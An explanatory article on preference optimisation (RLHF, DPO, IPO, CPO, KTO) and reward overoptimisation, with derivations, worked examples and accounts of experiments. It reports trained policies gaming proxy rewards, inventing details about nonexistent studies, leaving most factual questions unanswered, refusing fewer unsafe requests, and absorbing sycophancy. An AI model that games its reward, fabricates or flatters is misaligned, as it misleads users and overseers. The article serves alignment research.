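# CPO, KTO and other conservative preference-optimisation methods as defences against overoptimisation

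## What do RLHF and DPO optimise, and what is overoptimisation?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain knowledge and fluency from pretraining on large amounts of text. Preference optimisation is a later training stage that uses people's judgements about which answers are better to change which answers a model tends to give. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to these judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, has the same mathematical objective but doesn't use a separate scoring model.

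RLHF and DPO both train a model on an imperfect proxy for answer quality. When training optimises this proxy too far, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Several later training objectives limit this, for instance by keeping the model close to good examples or by capping how much any one example can contribute. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), both from 2024, are prominent examples that build on the mathematics of RLHF and DPO, although neither was proposed mainly as a defence against overoptimisation.

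### RLHF step by step

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good responses written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that SFT is not enough because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

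So the next step is to collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check for recent changes, and the user prefers that answer. The prompt is usually written x, the preferred response y_w (w for "win") and the dispreferred response y_l.

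To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances. DPO depends on this fact, which also means that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

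The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers train it to assign high probability to the recorded choices by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) averaged over the dataset.

In the last step they train the language model itself against the reward model. The model in training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

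E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over prompts from the data and responses drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For a sense of scale, drawing ten responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the best score moves the output distribution by about 1.4 nats, and keeping the best of a thousand moves it by about 5.9. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

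*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because a response is a string of discrete words, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they optimise it by reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps.

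### Deriving DPO

DPO rests on the observation that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, goes through the algebra line by line. For a single prompt, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

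If the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence. The bracket does not sum to one over all responses, so it needs a normaliser, Z(x), equal to that sum. After dividing by Z(x), what remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised bracket, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

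π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The ideal RLHF policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β. One extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times more likely relative to other responses when β = 1, and about 22,000 times more likely when β = 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model changes the relative probability by the same factor.

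Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π_r, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

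L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

The quantity β log( π / π_ref ) is a response's implicit reward, and the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be written in this form, up to a shift that depends on the prompt. In practice the loss takes four lines of code, and the policy learns from a fixed dataset of pairs, without a reward model or fresh samples. However, training no longer measures KL divergence, and β acts only through the pairs in the dataset.

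As an example with invented numbers, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer to the South African question a log-probability of −40 and the much shorter Zuma answer −5. After some training, the policy gives them −38 and −10. The log-ratios are then +2 and −5. Multiplying them by β gives implicit rewards of +0.2 and −0.5, so the margin is 0.7 and the loss is −log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.403.

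The gradient of the loss shows how hard this pair still pushes:

∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ].

The term in square brackets sets the direction of the update, pushing the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The factor in front sets the strength of the push, here 0.1 × 0.332 = 0.033. It is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

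| State of the policy | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Margin | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | −5 | +2 | −0.7 | 1.103 | 0.067 |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Some training | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.033 |
| Long training | +5 | −25 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

After the training in the example, the Zuma answer is still the more probable of the two because it is so short. The margin measures change from the reference policy, not which answer the policy would now give. To reach a margin of 3 at this β, the policy has to shift the odds between the answers by a factor of e^30, about ten trillion, and even then the gradient is not zero. A larger β restrains training because the loss on a pair becomes small after a smaller shift. At β = 0.5, the modest shift of +2 and −5 already gives a margin of 3.5 and a loss of 0.03.

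### Overoptimisation and its two sources

Overoptimisation occurs when further training improves the score on a preference signal, either a learned reward model or the recorded comparisons themselves, while true quality stalls or falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that optimising a summarising model harder against a reward model first improved its summaries, as judged by human raters, and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

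Overoptimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but badly on new data of the same kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the two by describing overoptimisation as relying too heavily on an external signal. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still be a poor target for optimisation. Liu and colleagues explain this by treating the learned reward as true quality plus an error that varies between responses. The errors may be small on average in the recorded data, but a policy trained to maximise the learned reward will drift towards responses whose quality that reward greatly overestimates.

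Those errors have two distinct sources.

A reward model's scores are less reliable for kinds of response that appear in few of its training comparisons. Training the policy makes this estimation error worse because it changes what the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes overoptimisation as a loss of accuracy in the scores as the policy's responses stop resembling those in the reward model's training set. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) frames the problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses that a given policy would produce. Where coverage is poor, an algorithm can reduce the risk through pessimism, which means assigning low values to responses that the data represent poorly.

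Misspecification is a fault in the signal itself, so it persists even with unlimited data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the formula r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of a response and s is another feature that the preference data reward. The paper constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. Flattery is a familiar candidate for s. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally how annotators' bias towards agreeable answers can pass into the learned reward, and how optimisation then amplifies that bias. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would measure the bias more precisely but would not remove it.

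Estimation error is the part of a reward model's error that would disappear with endless comparisons from the same labellers, covering everything the policy might write, and a model flexible enough to fit them. Misspecification is the error that would remain. Either can make a reward model overvalue long answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward model that has only seen cases in which longer answers were better, and so keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Comparisons between very long answers would correct this, unless the labellers simply liked long answers. A method that keeps the policy close to its data has a clear rationale against estimation error, but it does not remove a bias in the data itself.

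### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive because tracking true quality throughout a training run takes a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for the company's earlier InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, mostly using one with 1.2 billion parameters, and recorded how the gold score changed.

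The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and its course followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning the curve was

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

and for best-of-n sampling, where one draws n responses and keeps the proxy's favourite, it was R(d) = d(α − βd). The β in these formulas is a constant fitted to the data and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective. In nearly all of the reinforcement learning runs Gao and colleagues set that coefficient to zero.

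Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula cannot hold very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted well over the measured range. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

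One of their riddles, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the averages. Among ten responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, the top response was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Individual questions are noisy, however, and the gold model is itself only a model. Among 30,000 responses, the one the proxy scored highest was a remark about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

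Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, α barely depended on proxy size while β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score declined later and more gradually. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

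Adding the KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run early would, but did not raise the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, because random noise in the proxy would not explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the expected gold score would still rise by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. The gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, so the design excludes misspecified labels, which they name as the main limitation of the work. The curve therefore shows almost pure estimation error, although the smallest proxies may have been too small to reproduce the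 gold model with any amount of data.

### Later replications

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the size of the preference dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution, and the achievable gain over the reference policy grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } ),

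where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The reasoning is about selection. The best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by an amount that grows as √(log n). A budget of K nats allows a choice among about e^K responses, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M of them. Once K exceeds log M, further movement has no data behind it. On this account ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by some 40%.

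They tested the data half of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each proxy followed √(log M) closely, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training policies, so reinforcement learning could behave differently.

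Another way to add data where it is sparse is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 reinforcement learning runs. It trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from each family, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, though the gold score levelled off rather than collapsing.

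Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which they set at β = 0.005. That would fit the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a policy that stops near the peak shows a plateau. The direct evidence is slight, though. One exploratory run with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001) lost 0.067 standard deviations of gold score from its peak, while single runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. But losses in the main runs ranged from zero to 0.10.

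Behaviour can also change substantially while the gold score stays flat. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before reinforcement learning. Neither proxy tracked correctness. The proxies scored responses about the same whether or not they adopted a user's wrong suggestion, whereas the gold models scored those that did 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The proxies were trained on labels from those same gold models, but the prompts behind the comparisons seldom contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so the proxies probably had too few examples to learn from.

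## How can DPO overoptimise without a reward model?

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit and never needs scores for newly written responses, which is where the proxies in the gold-model experiment went wrong. The policy acts as its own reward model, because its probabilities determine the implicit reward β log( π / π_ref ). If that reward is too high for some kind of response, the policy already writes too many responses of that kind.

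### The summarisation experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) reports the closest counterpart to the gold-model experiment. Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, need no separate reward model. The paper compares DPO with two others, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three losses depend only on the margin, m.

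| Algorithm | Loss for one pair | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always favours a larger one |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pulls it towards 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops pushing once it reaches 1 |

The policies were Pythia models, an open family of language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, each model trained for one pass through 92,000 human comparisons of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. The researchers repeated this at seven values of β for every algorithm and model size, since a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries written by people, and the policy's win rate replaced the gold score. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across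 many runs matters more than any single result.

For all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, as the gold score does in reinforcement learning. Runs with a wide KL budget did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 comparisons. Their win rates then declined while KL divergence kept growing. Repeated training data cannot explain this decline, because no comparison had yet appeared twice. DPO and SLiC also produced similar curves with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

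The reinforcement learning formula from the gold-model experiment fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, and the earlier best-of-n formula is also a quadratic in d. The experiments therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't establish which formula describes the curve.

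DPO and SLiC performed much alike. SLiC stops pushing on a pair at a margin of 1, but at β = 0.1, reaching that margin already means shifting the odds between the two summaries by a factor of 22,000. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β and overoptimised less. Its inventors had predicted this, arguing that DPO's loss, which always falls as the margin grows, does not effectively enforce the KL constraint.

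The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference than larger models did at the same β, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately. The largest models were less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO they showed little or none. In the gold-model experiment, by contrast, policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, while larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. A likely reason is that enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges its reward model, since they are the same network.

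### Length and accuracy

Length bias could explain the overoptimisation, because preference datasets often favour longer answers and DPO amplifies that bias. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an added penalty on length. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, perhaps more steeply than before. At low KL divergence, the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one.

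They also measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length was most predictive in small models, and in models of any size with a small KL budget. They hypothesise that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good examples from bad. So a small KL budget limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it learns the right thing.

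The usual training statistics did not predict the decline either. One can test the implicit reward like a reward model, by measuring how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate equally poorly. Accuracy and loss are both computed on responses in the dataset, whereas the win rate depends on the responses the policy now generates.

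### The three-response example

DPO's loss constrains only differences between responses that someone compared. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a prompt that has three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3. The dataset contains two comparisons of y1 with y2 and none involving y3. The labeller preferred y1 in one comparison and y2 in the other.

Suppose that the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability. The margin in the first comparison is then m = β log( π(y1) / π(y2) ), and the margin in the second is −m. The total loss is

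−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The only condition for a minimum is that y1 and y2 have the same probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets it. So does (0, 0, 1), understood as the limit of policies that make y1 and y2 equally and vanishingly rare, and so does everything in between. The table adds invented numbers, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

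| Policy (y1, y2, y3) | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.386 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.386 | 0.22 |
| (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 1.386 | 1.59 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.389 | 0.10 |

The third policy almost always gives an answer that no labeller has seen, yet it has a lower loss than the fourth, which stays much closer to the reference.

Each minimum corresponds to a different reward for y3. At β = 0.1, the third policy is the ideal RLHF policy for a reward function that scores y3 about 0.76 points above the other two responses, which would mean that labellers choose it over either of them 68% of the time. The data don't support that score, because they contain no comparisons involving y3. A separate reward model would lack those comparisons too and might also overrate y3, but it would give y3 one definite score, and the KL term would then penalise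 the policy for moving towards y3. If the reward model scored all three responses equally, the only RLHF optimum would be the reference policy.

The same freedom exists at full scale. Rafailov and colleagues write each comparison as a row of a matrix with one column for every possible response to every prompt. The row has +1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the dispreferred response's column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by the policy's log-ratios gives the difference that enters the loss. Any change to the log-ratios that preserves all these products leaves the loss unchanged. The TL;DR data supply 92,000 rows, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) allows about 10^235 different fifty-token summaries of a single post. With so many more columns than rows, the matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that its rows do not determine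 a unique log-ratio for every response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on responses outside the data.

The conflicting labels give the loss a finite minimum, but the problem would arise without them. With only the first comparison, the loss would depend on the ratio π(y1) / π(y2) and fall as that ratio grew. The probability of y1 could drop from 0.4 to 0.01 and the loss would still fall, provided that the probability of y2 dropped by a larger factor.

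To test whether this happens in training, the researchers built a toy version of text generation with three choices at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three sequences, then trained it on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at all three values of β they tested. The probability tended to collect on a few of those sequences, and repeated runs of DPO gave noticeably different results. Training on a single comparison is an extreme case, but it shows that β alone does not always prevent this drift.

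They also propose a token-level explanation for why a low β is risky. A DPO model's output scores can be read as estimates of the reward still to come after each possible next token. The value of a half-written answer is then a soft maximum over all next tokens, including many that never follow that text in the data. As β shrinks, the soft maximum approaches an ordinary maximum, which picks out the most inflated estimate. This is an interpretation of the results that the experiments do not test directly.

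### Likelihood displacement

The three-response example shows what the loss permits, but not where a real network will move probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this through a side effect they call likelihood displacement, where the preferred response loses probability even though the loss is falling. The margin still grows because the dispreferred response loses more. The probability lost by both must go to other responses. The researchers call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

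DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even in a very simple setting. In one set of experiments, each model trained with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and both the preferred and the dispreferred answer were one token long. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When the small model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, while the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

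The cause is how a language model represents tokens. It stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the model's current internal state. DPO's gradient pushes the state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. As a crude illustration, suppose each vector is a single number for how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at +1 and "Never" at +2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so training pushes the state in the affirmative direction. Moving it one unit lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but it is also more likely to answer "Yes".

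Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the analysis leads to a similar conclusion for them. The preferred response tends to lose more probability when the two responses are more alike in the model's internal representation. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score for full-length responses and tested it by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Displacement increased with the score across the groups, as predicted, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

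DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is being trained to refuse them. In one experiment, two chat models were each trained to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of their own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The DPO loss improved throughout training, so the models overoptimised the recorded comparisons even though the labels correctly ranked refusals above compliance.

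Adding an imitation term, which directly raises the probability of good responses, prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar raised the refusal rate more than the imitation term did.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trace displacement to the penalty itself. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a variant of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset:

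β · Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over the responses to x in the data.

A term in this sum is negative whenever the policy gives a response less probability than the reference did, and it is lowest when the policy's probability is 1/e, or 37%, of the reference's. A full KL divergence cannot fall below zero, because probability removed from some responses adds to the penalty on others. The variant does not penalise probability added to responses outside the data. If one of those responses has at least as high a reward as a response in the data, the variant's best policy therefore cuts the response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability, whether or not labellers preferred it. This condition is easy to meet because the data contain only two responses and there are countless others outside.

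The proof does not establish where a DPO run will end up, because it concerns the ideal solution to the variant, and DPO's loss follows equally well from the ordinary RLHF objective. When Asadi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr with DPO and measured KL divergence on fresh responses, a larger β still kept the policy closer to the reference. However, the combined log-ratio of the two responses fell sharply during training. Their algorithm adds a penalty for both responses moving in the same direction.

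We should expect the preferred responses to lose some probability when training works. The reference policy has usually had supervised fine-tuning on these responses, so they resemble its own samples. No other policy can assign the reference policy's samples a higher average log-probability than the reference policy itself does, so any real change in behaviour will tend to lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall and found the familiar hump-shaped curve, with summaries improving as the preferred responses lost probability, up to a point, and then getting worse.

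Raising the probability of preferred responses does not guarantee quality. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes research in which higher likelihoods did not reliably accompany better performance and sometimes accompanied worse. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is therefore weak evidence of overoptimisation unless one also knows which responses have become more likely.

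### When does the equivalence with RLHF fail?

DPO's justification comes from its equivalence to RLHF, so the limits of that equivalence matter. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms that the two methods lead to the same policy if they use the same β and fitted reward. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, however, that the derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, while training in practice searches a restricted set.

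Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim a further limit. Under the ideal RLHF policy π*, the log-odds between the two responses in a pair are

log( π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

If the reference policy favours the dispreferred response strongly enough, the result is negative, and even the ideal RLHF policy remains more likely to give that response. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the reference log-probabilities were −40 for the Ramaphosa answer and −5 for the Zuma answer, so the log-odds start at −35. A reward gap of 3, enough for 95% of labellers to choose Ramaphosa, adds 30 at β = 0.1. This brings the log-odds to −5, so the ideal policy is still about 150 times more likely to write the Zuma answer.

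Yang and colleagues calculated that this would happen for 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. But the reward term in their calculation averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. At this β, that average corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, for which labellers would agree with the recorded preference just 50.5% of the time. With gaps this small, the 45.5% consists mostly of pairs in which the reference policy already gave the dispreferred response more probability, which a difference in length can be enough to cause.

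Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the ideal RLHF policy favours the preferred response in every pair. The proof does not support this condition, because neither half of it depends on which response the ideal policy favours. The half that shows equivalence assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the better response sometimes loses. The half that shows a difference assumes a pair that always receives the same label. With enough Bradley–Terry labels, the RLHF optimum also minimises the DPO loss, even for pairs that violate the theorem's condition, but it does not when a pair always receives the same label, even if the pair satisfies the condition.

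The experiments are more informative about poor reference policies. Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, DPO achieved length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%, and their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), achieved 24% to 28%. This CPO is unrelated to contrastive preference optimisation. It is also not conservative, because it requires a larger margin than DPO and so pushes the policy harder. With an unspoiled reference, just treating negative reference log-odds as zero gave a win rate of 24%, against 34% for the full method. The gains may therefore come more from the stronger push than from satisfying the theorem's condition.

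One-sided labels, which half of the proof assumes, can also cause overoptimisation more generally. Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair of answers. Suppose that 73% of people would prefer the first answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. RLHF with the true reward would produce a margin of exactly 1. DPO, given a single label in favour of the first answer, can always lower its loss on that pair by widening the margin further, whichever answer the reference policy favoured. A reward model fitted to the same label can also lower its loss by exaggerating the gap. But in RLHF developers can test the reward model and stop fitting it before the policy changes, whereas in DPO every step that exaggerates the gap also changes the policy.

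## What makes a preference objective conservative?

A preference objective is conservative if it limits how far training can move the policy on weak evidence. Many later objectives restrain training more than DPO does, though some have confusingly similar names.

### The names CPO and cDPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). According to *InPars+* (2025), they aimed to overcome two weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning: the quality of the human translations limits the model, and imitation cannot teach it to reject the errors in them.

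Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a different method from CPO. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it in a 2023 note. It keeps DPO's reference policy and softens the preference labels. CPO can also stand for chain of preference optimisation (2024), which learns from preferences between reasoning steps, and for constrained policy optimisation (2017), a reinforcement learning algorithm that enforces safety limits.

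"Conservative" describes an objective's effect on training, whatever its inventors intended. Neither CPO nor KTO was published as a "conservative" method.

### Pessimism and coverage

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot test whether an action is as good as estimated. Conservative algorithms are therefore pessimistic, valuing each action near the bottom of its plausible range.

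Suppose labellers compared responses A and B with the same third response, and A won 70 of its 100 comparisons while B won 4 of its 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's estimated reward is 0.85 above the third response's and B's is 1.39 above it. B's estimate is higher but less certain, with a standard error of 1.12 against 0.22 for A. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate leaves 0.63 for A and 0.27 for B, so a pessimistic algorithm ranks A higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF policy would multiply the odds of B over A by about 220 if it used the plain estimates, but would multiply the odds of A over B by about 37 if it used the lowered ones.

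B may really be the better response, in which case pessimism forgoes an improvement. The benefit appears when there are many candidates. Suppose the true reward r(y) of every response lies within κ(y) of its estimate r̂(y), and the algorithm picks the response ŷ with the highest r̂(y) − κ(y). For any competing response y*,

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − κ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − κ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2κ(y*).

The outer steps use the error bounds, and the middle step holds because ŷ had the highest score. The chosen response can therefore fall short of the competitor by at most 2κ(y*), however uncertain the other estimates are. An algorithm that picks the response with the highest estimate can fall short by κ(y*) + κ(ŷ), where ŷ is now the response it picks. This κ(ŷ) is often large, because responses with uncertain estimates are the most likely to get the highest estimate by chance.

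This difference determines how much coverage an algorithm needs. A common measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x), where π is a policy and μ is the distribution that produced the data. If a policy gives one response half the time and μ produces it 5% of the time, the ratio for that response is 10. All-policy concentrability requires a modest coefficient for every policy that training might consider. Language models can hardly meet this condition, because some possible policy always gives a response that μ would produce once in a billion samples. Single-policy concentrability requires a modest coefficient only for the policy one hopes to match. Pessimism can make this weaker condition sufficient, so several proofs of guarantees against overoptimisation rely on pessimism.

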